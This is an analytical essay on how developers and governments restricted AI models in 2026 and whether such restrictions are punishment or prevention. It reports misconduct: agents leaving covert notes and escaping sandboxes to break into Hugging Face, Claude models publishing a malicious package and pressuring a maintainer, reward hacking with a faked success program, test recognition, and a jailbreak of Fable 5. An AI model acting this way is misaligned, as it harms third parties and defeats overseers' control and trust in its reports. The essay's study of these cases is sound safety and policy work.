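Mythos 5 did badly in both, but the rank correlation between the columns across all eight models is zero. Knowing which of two models behaved worse in the hacking exercise would therefore not help predict which was more likely to try to escape. Anthropic cautions against reading the order too precisely, because the results depend on details of the automated system that ran the tests. In a third simulation, based on an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, none of the eight models carried out the attack.

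Researchers have also trained models to misbehave in one way and looked for other faults. Much of this work concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored instead of doing the task. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. Both learned to cheat, and one sometimes replaced a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Both also cheated on unfamiliar tasks similar to the training ones, but showed essentially no wider misbehaviour, such as sabotage or helping malicious users. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), an OpenAI study, reward-hacking versions of two models likewise scored 0 percent on the main measure of misalignment.

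Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that earlier studies got the opposite result. Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that cheating learned in the company's real coding environments spread to sabotage and cooperation with malicious actors, though an AISI team that tried to reproduce this saw it only inconsistently. In Anthropic's assessment, a version of Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat attacked the simulated Hugging Face in 38 percent of runs, which also supports a link. Cheating on a test therefore seems to be good evidence that a model will cheat on similar tests, but much less reliable evidence that it will do something worse.

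Small changes of setting can matter too. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) gave models simple economic games, such as dividing money with a stranger, and reworded each game without changing the stakes. A statistical model fitted to the choices made under some wordings often predicted choices under a new wording less well than a model fitted to the new wording directly. Most of the models they tested were small or old by 2026 standards, and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, was more consistent than the others.

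Evaluations of the same model can appear to conflict. In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In its own evaluations, OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings could be right, because AISI measured one kind of attack and OpenAI measured an overall rate. AISI's result could support a restriction on that kind of attack, but not a general judgment that Astra is the more reckless model.

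Forecasts work better when the test closely resembles normal use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply, and counted the bad replies to predict how often the model would misbehave after release. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had picked because they had led earlier models to misbehave were right about the direction only 54 percent of the time, close to chance.

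So a dramatic failure in a hard test is a poor guide to everyday conduct. But the successful method also has limits, and it underestimated one kind of deception by a factor of 21. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10 percent chance of containing it. The method is least able to forecast severe and rare harms, which matter most for restrictions.

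### Whether siblings share a fault

The figure of 50 percent for Birch also needs support. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that rates of refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones varied less within the Llama and Qwen model families than between them, though the differences were not statistically significant. Williams and colleagues found that for many kinds of misbehaviour, a new model's rate was close to its predecessor's. Assuming no change was about as accurate overall as their simulation.

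Other results point the other way. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) counted misaligned emails that models sent in simulated commerce. The rates for models from the same developer had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 10 percentage points, while the developers' averages had a standard deviation of only about 2. Averaging hides some variation, which exaggerates the contrast, but these results show no sign that a model's developer predicts its honesty. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a suite of tests for misbehaviour by AI agents, the rate of misbehaviour was 12.5 percent for GPT-5.4 and 18.5 percent for the smallest model in its family.

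Anthropic's assessment also compares two more closely related models: the released Mythos 5 and a copy taken midway through its training, then given more training on when to stop. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean the model more often explained away inconvenient evidence, the copy averaged about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. So models that share half their training can differ noticeably.

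"Same training" is too vague to justify a fixed number. A developer that restricts Birch because of Alder should be able to say which part of the training probably caused the fault and whether Birch had it too. Otherwise, the developer could test Birch, which would be cheaper than a long restriction and fairer to people who want to use the model.

### Models that recognise a test

People on a job trial usually behave better than they otherwise would, and a model might do the same when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked a model to judge whether records of another model's work came from tests or from real use. It correctly identified at least 98.9 percent of the records from traditional tests and mistook only 5.4 percent of real conversations for tests.

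Suppose that most reckless models behave well when they recognise a test, so that testing catches only 10 percent of them instead of 60. A clean result would then lower Alder's forecast risk only from 2.5 to 2.3 percent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a model's alignment because the model seemed to know about the evaluation.

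Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 did severe harm only in runs where it treated at least part of the situation as fake, which it was. It might have behaved well if the victims had been real. But Mythos 5 had also reasoned that it was in a simulation when it was attacking real systems. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews research in which the effects of test awareness differ in size and direction from model to model, so no single correction to the 60 and 2 percent figures would suit every model.

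### Choosing the prior and the threshold

The starting figure of 5 percent is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If only 1 percent of models like Alder were reckless, the same incident would raise its forecast risk to 7.7 percent. If 20 percent were, the risk would be 26.6 percent. A pretrial risk tool can draw on the records of many defendants, but a developer may have built only a few dozen models, and the older ones may be poor evidence about the newest.

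A developer that already wants to restrict Alder could choose the higher figure and present the result as arithmetic. Writing the numbers down before the test would guard against this. Williams and colleagues similarly fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results they would use to check them.

Even with a perfect forecast, the developer would need a threshold to decide what to do. The table applies three possible thresholds for expected harm to the models in the example, where Cedar is unrelated to Alder.

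| Model | Expected harm | Limit of 0.05 | Limit of 0.15 | Limit of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, after the incident | 0.188 | Restrict | Restrict | Leave alone |
| Birch, after Alder's incident | 0.102 | Restrict | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Alder, after the developer finds the fault | 0.038 | Leave alone | Leave alone | Leave alone |
| Cedar, untested | 0.245 | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

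One way to choose a limit is to weigh the harm a restriction prevents against the burden it imposes, as Mayson did for detention. Then, if a model can do ten times as much harm, a tenth of the probability justifies the same restriction. But Cedar is probably also more useful than Alder, so people would lose more if it were withheld, and its limit should be higher than Alder's.

Choosing a limit requires a judgment about how much risk other people should bear, which cannot be derived from Bayes' rule. Mayson makes this point about New Jersey, where courts may detain a defendant on a risk tool's recommendation alone. The tool's designer chose the score at which it recommends detention, and so in practice set the legal standard. A developer that never states a limit still applies one, but outsiders can only infer it from which models the developer does and doesn't restrict.

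## Restricting an AI system after it is caught misbehaving

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies then limited what their models could do, and published enough about the limits for outsiders to judge whether the companies were responding to what the models had done or to what the models might do next.

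### The incidents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the incident to May, two months before anyone outside the company noticed it. Copies of unreleased research models were training on separate tasks and were not supposed to communicate, but they learned to leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplies software packages, and then to reach the internet through it. On 4 July their activity crashed the server. Staff rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and resumed testing without understanding what the agents had been using it for. By 8 July the agents had set up a new message board.

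The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must attack a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck looked for solutions elsewhere. On 10 July one of them found login credentials for Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and over the next few days agents ran their own code on dozens of its servers. Most of these agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

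A model that OpenAI calls Internal Model 1 (IM1) did most of this. Instances of GPT-5.6 Sol joined in and copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

After OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own tests and found three intrusions, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it with access.

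- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

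In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into real systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

In AISI's case, testers had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI found no resulting harm, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often said that attacking would be harmful when testers asked it separately. Newer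 Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested.

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed further, milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website, run commands on a server through a basic software flaw, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

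### What the companies restricted

OpenAI set out most of its limits in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and Anthropic set out most of its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The table also includes the halt that Anthropic announced in October, as reported in NewsRadio 630 WLAP's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026). Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for success, and a model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts.

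| Measure | Models it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI quarantined IM1's weights | IM1 | Unclear |
| OpenAI paused research work in which models could run code or use the internet | Frontier models in its research clusters | Project by project, as each meets new security rules |
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning | Its latest models intended for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | A model it had not yet trained | When smaller runs give more evidence of alignment |
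| OpenAI monitors training and tests that involve tools | Every model at least as capable as Sol | Standing rule |
| Anthropic paused cybersecurity tests | Pre-release models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic paused riskier training environments | Pre-release models | Mostly after several weeks, though some still awaited review in August |
| Anthropic requires offline sandboxes by default, and live monitoring, in cybersecurity tests | Pre-release models with reduced safeguards, whoever tests them | Standing rule |
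| Anthropic removed live internet access from all internal evaluations | Every model it evaluates internally | When its monitoring can detect such behaviour |

Only the quarantine singles out a model for what it did. OpenAI's two-week pause, as worded, did not cover IM1, because OpenAI never meant to release IM1. Most of these measures were prompted by the incidents but also cover models that had not misbehaved, so claim A, that a restriction triggered by conduct is always punishment, does not apply to them.

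The limits could still be a punishment, because people sometimes punish collectively. A teacher who keeps a whole class after school because one pupil threw a chair is punishing every child in it. A better reason to think the limits are not a punishment is that the incidents were evidence about the test environments as well as the models. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying on a single layer of defence, and a sandbox with a security flaw is dangerous whichever model runs in it.

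### Applying the five tests

A limit based on forecast risk should ease when the risk falls. Anthropic restarted its internal cybersecurity tests after it moved the riskiest sandboxes to stronger isolation and installed a program that detects an attempted escape, blocks it and alerts a human. The limits had eased by late August, although the seriousness of the earlier break-ins had not changed since July. The October halt can be tested in the same way, because Anthropic named the condition that would end it. If its monitors come to catch this behaviour and its models still stay offline, something other than forecast risk will have to explain the halt.

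Under most of these rules, the companies already restrict equally dangerous models that have not misbehaved. The quarantine of IM1 is a harder case. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then an upcoming model, might have critical cyber capabilities. It required its strictest security for Astra and monitored every use of the model with tools, but continued some of its training. OpenAI quarantined IM1, although IM1 was probably less capable than Astra.

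Factors other than blame could explain this. IM1 had shown a tendency to attack outsiders when stuck on a task, while the concern about Astra was its ability. OpenAI also gave up relatively little by quarantining IM1, since customers were never going to use it.

The length of the restrictions mostly followed the time that engineers needed. OpenAI described its two-week restriction as time to strengthen its research environments and test them against attack. Anthropic considered the behaviours behind its October halt significantly less severe than the summer's break-ins, yet they led to a wider limit, on all internal evaluations instead of only those for cybersecurity. If the limits had been punishments matched to severity, the October one would have been narrower. The wider limit makes sense if the October cases showed that the problem was not confined to hacking exercises.

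Anthropic restricted its testing before it had found Claude at fault, so the restriction was not based on guilt. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, when it had seen only that Claude might have reached the internet, and it identified the three intrusions the next day. A week later it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On 9 September it revised that view and called the behaviour misaligned, but by then it had already restarted most of what it had paused.

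In Axios's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic said it paused training in some environments to give itself time to deploy live monitoring and harden its sandboxes. OpenAI wrote that its standards for monitoring, alignment and security had to stay ahead of the risks. Anthropic also described its response as consistent with a "blameless postmortem culture", an engineering practice in which investigators look for causes instead of someone to blame. That phrase is weaker evidence than it seems that Anthropic did not blame Claude. Anthropic used it to introduce a promise to act as if the responsibility were its own, which spares its testing partner from blame more than it spares Claude.

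Both companies had customers and governments to reassure, and a company can easily shape its account of its reasons. But the first four tests support the same conclusion, and restricting a system to reassure the public is not blaming it either.

### What "misaligned" implies about blame

Calling a model misaligned means that its behaviour or goals depart from what its developers intended. The term is technical and does not imply fault. But Anthropic also called its models' conduct reckless and Mythos 5's reading of its situation negligent, and criminal courts use those words to grade guilt. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), it described Mythos 5's conduct as "a severe form of dishonesty", which is harder to read as a technical description.

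In criminal law, a reckless person typically knows of a risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person misses a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Anthropic defines recklessness as a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, which a model could have without being aware of any risk.

Anthropic's investigators tried to find out what Mythos 5 was aware of. They showed separate instances of the model the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and these instances judged 79 percent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so about 1 percent of the time. The investigators also replayed the run from just before the model committed to the malicious package, adding signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent,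 but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a blunt statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

In a human defendant, this would look like evidence of guilty knowledge. But a developer interested only in prediction would want the same evidence. Accurate instructions should solve the problem if Mythos 5 attacked because its instructions misled it, but they won't if it would have attacked whatever it believed.

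Culpability also requires that the agent could have avoided the wrong, and the evidence on this is mixed. When investigators inserted a reminder of which systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 percent of replays if the reminder came immediately before its next step, but in only 40 percent if it came three steps earlier. So the model can respond to a rule, but it soon goes back to what it was already doing. Many people would consider a human with this difficulty only partly responsible.

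The companies' own part in the misconduct is another obstacle to blame. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to IM1, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and that training had reinforced this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company first understood the break-in mainly as a security problem, and only later as models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A company that rewarded such behavior in training is badly placed to condemn a model for similar behavior elsewhere, but it still has an excellent reason to restrict the model.

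### Which agent did it

Individual instances carried out the break-ins and had finished long before anyone imposed restrictions, so no later restriction could burden them. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours each, and the company found the January case in August. In OpenAI's case, it is hard to say which instance did what, because agents shared discoveries and took over one another's goals. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

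It is more natural to blame the model than a single instance, since all its instances share the same weights and therefore the same tendencies. For forecasting, the model is clearly the right thing to judge. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it realised that the target was real, but when investigators replayed the run, it kept attacking in most of the replays. Anyone who judged the model by the original run alone would have underestimated the danger.

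The case for blaming every instance of Mythos 5 is weaker. While one was uploading malware, others were presumably doing ordinary work. The model took severely harmful actions about 80 percent of the time in Anthropic's simulations, so many of the others might well have done the same in its place. But we do not normally punish people for what they would have done in someone else's place.

A successor model is even further removed from the misconduct. Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about a third of the same simulations, which may give Anthropic good reason to restrict it, but that reason comes from the model's own results. Guilt is harder to pass on to a successor. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a convict whose psychological connections to himself at the time of the crime are now weak deserves less punishment, and perhaps none.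 On that view, a model that has had months of further training might inherit a little of its predecessor's guilt, though I know of no way to tell how much.

A restriction imposed on the wrong agent can still be punishment, because punishment can fall on a *supposed* offender. If Anthropic sincerely believed Mythos 5.1 was guilty of the PyPI attack and cut off its internet access for that reason, it would be punishing the wrong agent. Prevention does not run this risk, because Anthropic could take every model offline in October without deciding which of them had done what.

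### Retraining

Unlike a restriction, retraining changes the model itself. As part of their responses, Anthropic promised more training on the behaviour behind the PyPI attack, and OpenAI brought forward its alignment training.

Some retraining is plainly repair. In February 2026 Anthropic's staff noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training, restored a copy saved before the habit appeared, and changed the training tasks. In April Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of them, returning each to use only after fixing it. It would be odd to call corrections to the training material a punishment of the model.

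Further training of a model that already has the fault is closer to compulsory treatment. C.S. Lewis objected to compulsory treatment for criminals in *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), arguing that replacing punishment with cure was more dangerous than it sounded because a sentence ends when the offender has served what he deserves, while treatment continues until the experts are satisfied. The objection is serious for a person who had his own values before the state intervened. It is weaker for a model whose values came from the same developer's training a few months earlier, though it would gain force if models turned out to have lasting values and an interest in keeping them.

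Even then, retraining would not be punishment on Hoskins's definition, which requires an intention to burden and to censure. Retraining would work just as well if the model welcomed it. Psychologists use "punishment" for any consequence that makes a behaviour less frequent, and in that sense reinforcement learning routinely punishes models. But this sense does not require wrongdoing, since a model can get a low score for a mistake in arithmetic.

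Developers also have a practical reason not to penalise a model every time they catch it misbehaving, because the penalties might soon reduce detections without reducing misbehaviour. Anthropic modified the monitor in its training environments so that models would have no incentive to evade it, and it tries not to train on models' written reasoning, to avoid teaching them to hide their thinking.

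### Whether anyone can punish a model

In 1386 a court at Falaise in Normandy had a sow hanged for killing a child. This was punishment under the working definition, because the court imposed death as the supposedly just consequence of a crime, but it was absurd because the sow could not have been culpable. People could punish a model in the same sense, but it is doubtful whether a model could deserve the punishment, or whether anything a developer did would be a burden to it.

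The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we cannot hold a machine responsible unless we can punish it, and that we cannot punish it unless it can suffer. The suffering requirement may be too strict, since courts fine companies, which cannot suffer either. In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) use the comparison with companies to build a coherent case for convicting AI systems. They conclude that doing so would still not be justified, because it would require radical legal changes and have significant drawbacks, and they prefer to adjust the laws that apply to people. The comparison is also imperfect because a fine on a company reaches shareholders and managers who can change its conduct, while cutting off a model's internet access mainly inconveniences researchers and users.

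Nobody has settled whether current models have moral standing, meaning that what happens to them matters for their own sake. This uncertainty is a fairly small problem for preventive restrictions, because the danger a model poses to people is a reason to restrict it either way. If the model has standing, the developer should also keep the burden on it as light as safety allows. The uncertainty is a bigger problem for punishment, which is pointless if the model has no standing and unjust if it has standing but is not to blame.

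People may want to punish AI systems anyway. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2021), Lima, Cha, Jeon and colleagues found that members of the public wanted to punish automated agents for harm, even though they did not attribute mental states to the agents or expect the punishment to achieve deterrence or retribution.

If people want to punish an AI system even when they believe punishment would be useless, that desire could distort policy. A developer might delete a model, or keep it offline for an extra year, because the public would see a milder response as an insult to the victims. The responses in 2026 show little sign of this. Both companies lifted many of their limits within weeks, which a company trying to satisfy a demand for retribution would not do. The public may also be more likely to direct its anger at the developers, who can pay compensation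 and feel ashamed.

### When a restriction would become punitive

IM1's quarantine is the measure that could most easily become punishment. If OpenAI had announced that IM1 would be quarantined for a year for entering dozens of servers, and Sol for a month for copying a dataset, matching the terms to the harm would suggest that it was giving each model what it deserved. This wouldn't be proof, because a worse break-in can be evidence of a more dangerous model. But a restriction based on forecast risk would also depend on new tests and better sandboxes during the year.

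Suppose OpenAI traced the behaviour to particular training tasks, retrained IM1 without them, confirmed the improvement in realistic tests, and still kept it restricted. This would be strong evidence of punishment if customers wanted the model, but weaker evidence for an internal research model, because OpenAI might have better models by then and no reason to bring this one back. Refusing to retest IM1 when somebody had a use for it would be stronger evidence.

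A developer might also keep IM1 in quarantine as an example to other models. This is plausible because developers train models on public text, so later models will probably be trained on accounts of what happened to IM1. But publishing an account of the quarantine does not make it an example unless the developer also keeps the restriction, or makes it harsher, for the sake of those later models.

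### Deterring models with threats

A developer could go further and tell its models that any model caught attacking a real system will permanently lose internet access. One view is that this would be punishment, even if the developer called it something else. A threat works only if the consequence is unwelcome and the developer is willing to carry it out. If a model attacks someone and the developer then fixes the fault, the developer must still restrict the model, or the threat will no longer deter other models. The restriction would then be imposed because of the attack and would continue after the danger had passed.

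The reply is that aiming to deter does not make a restriction a punishment. A car park that charges £50 for overstaying wants to discourage drivers from doing so. It will collect from a man who has since sold his car, but it need not think him wicked. A developer could likewise treat the loss of internet access as the consequence of an attack. Under the working definition, this would be punishment only if the developer imposed it because the model was guilty.

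The reply seems right about the word, but it leaves the developer without a justification. The car park can point to terms that the driver accepted when he parked, but a model accepts no terms. Once the model is harmless, the developer cannot appeal to the danger it poses either, and the only justification left is deterring other models. If models have moral standing, deterrence burdens one agent to influence others, and the usual defence of doing this to a human being is that he deserved it. A developer that relied on deterrence would therefore probably have to argue about guilt after all, and show which agent was guilty and whether it could have acted otherwise.

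Threats are also unlikely to work. An instance that will be gone when its task ends would be deterred only if it cared what happened to later instances. Threats might instead change what models admit. When Anthropic's investigators asked Mythos 5 whether its actions were doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, and 27 percent when they described its answer as a private note that operators would not read. A state threatens burglars partly because it cannot rewrite their dispositions, but a developer can try to change a model's. Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced biased reasoning in its models without threats.

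## Restricting every model of a capability class

A developer can restrict a model for what it is able to do, without waiting for a break-in. It tests the model at something dangerous, such as hacking, or presumes the ability from a cruder measurement, such as how much computing power went into training. Any model above a threshold then faces limits on who may use it or what help it may give, or must be monitored more closely, regardless of its past conduct.

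### Three ways of drawing the line

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations to use in securing their own software. Access was uneven even within the US government. According to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, the National Security Agency had the model, but CISA, the agency that helps to defend civilian networks, did not. Tests by AISI supported Anthropic's assessment of the model's hacking ability. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

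OpenAI works from a written threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions, either of which earns a model the rating "Critical" for cybersecurity:

- It can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, and build working attacks on them, without human help.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish.

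In early August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, met the threshold, so it began to tighten its safeguards. In further tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to get that rating.

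Astra's rating came with limits on its use. At launch, the model would help with defensive work such as reviewing code but would not create exploits (working attacks on a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI restricted the advanced uses to a small group of testers and planned to admit vetted defenders later through a programme called Daybreak. It also monitored every task in which outside users gave the model tools. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these safeguards might block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

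Three months later the rating looked well founded. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps had spent five months building a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra broke into it in all 11 runs that finished, and that its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI also rates Critical, did so in all 12. The successor's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results bear mostly on the second of OpenAI's conditions, and AISI says they support the rating. But *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (AISI, 2026) also reports that testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public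 could get them to do. Nobody was defending the network either, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Act lets the developer decide which limits on the model will reduce the risk.

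### The June 2026 directive

One restriction from 2026 fits neither pattern. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

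The order did not cover American users, but they lost access too. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

A report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") prompted the order. Their prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. The government was therefore responding to a newly discovered weakness in a safeguard, not to misconduct by the model or to its ability alone. Fable 5 had only done what its users asked, and the government had presumably known about the ability when the models came out.

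Anthropic thought the vulnerability was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same evening, the company complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but others can easily check it because the company named the models.

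The restriction ended in stages. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong. On 26 June the Commerce Department sent a letter restoring access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners". The letter did not mention Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and customers regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

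### Are these restrictions punishment?

The limits on Mythos Preview and Astra do well on all five tests. Neither developer had to find that its model had done wrong, and neither said that it had. OpenAI gave danger as its reason in August and did not change it. The limits also eased as the risk fell. Anthropic released a Mythos-class model to the public once it had safeguards it trusted, and OpenAI released Astra after some weeks of work on its own. The European presumption also does well, since a developer that can show its model is safe may avoid the extra duties.

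This makes a capability threshold look like quarantine, but the comparison fits one of the two dangers OpenAI distinguishes better than the other. A malicious person could use a model like Astra to cause serious harm, or the model could take harmful actions that nobody asked for. In the first case the model resembles the infected traveller, who can pass on a disease without choosing to. In the second it is closer to Slobogin's gang member, and if models can choose in the relevant sense, there is some reason to let them choose well. But the gang member belongs to a violent gang, and a model above a threshold has shown no such allegiance, so OpenAI mostly fears what the model's skill makes possible.

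A threshold could still be a pretext. Suppose a legislature resents an AI company and sets a compute threshold just below what that company's model used and just above what any rival's model used. The rule would name and blame nobody, but the company would be right to suspect that it was the target. Signs of a pretext include a figure that no expert proposed, a rule adopted after a dispute with the company, and an official who can't say what would happen to an equally capable model from a rival.

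The June directive is more open to this suspicion than the others. It named two models of one company instead of setting a general rule, and Chief Justice Warren objected to the law in *United States v. Brown* for the same reason. The government had also blacklisted Anthropic as a supplier that spring. NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models After US Bans Use* (2026) covers that dispute alongside the order. If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the government also left equal risks unrestricted.

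The directive was probably an overreaction to weak evidence rather than a punishment. Fable 5's safeguards held back much more capability than those of weaker models, so a small hole in them was more worrying than the same hole elsewhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. The government lifted the directive within 18 days, once Anthropic had closed the hole, though its quarrel with the company went on. Nobody has explained well why the directive covered Mythos 5, which never had Fable 5's safeguards and which only trusted partners could use.

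### Models that have behaved well

The most natural objection to class-wide limits is that they restrict models with good records. Astra played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the exercise that had led to the break-in, and gave the models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to do so in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none, but OpenAI rated Astra, not Sol, Critical.

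Astra's record is not spotless, since AISI found that it attacked software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. But the stronger reason to restrict it is that good conduct protects people only against a model's own misbehavior, and not against people who misuse it. A pharmacist locks up the morphine because of what a thief could do with it. When OpenAI tried to talk Astra into giving forbidden help with hacking, the model refused 91.5 percent of the time, against 59 percent for Sol. Despite that large improvement, about one attempt in twelve is left for the other safeguards to catch, and any help that gets past them is more useful to a criminal because Astra is better at hacking. As in the earlier example of the invented model Cedar, a stronger model can have the higher expected harm without having done anything.

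The reply is weaker for limits that guard against the model itself. If Astra is less inclined than Sol to exceed its instructions, a developer that halts Astra's tasks more readily needs to explain why. Astra's greater skill is a reason, because a rare lapse would do more damage. But the developer should not rely on that reason indefinitely without checking how rare Astra's lapses are.

Some of the burden also falls on people who have done nothing wrong. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The classifier that ended the June dispute blocks even more routine coding work. Fable 5 turns down these programmers' requests because a criminal might misuse the same help, much as a quarantine holds healthy travellers because others might be infected.

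### Errors in the capability measure

A class-wide limit depends on accurate measurement of the capability. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not determine how much better the model was in practice at finding them. These findings support Anthropic's decision, though on narrower grounds than some of the publicity at the time. They also suggest that if one developer is seven months ahead, withholding its model gives defenders about seven months to repair their software before similar models arrive.

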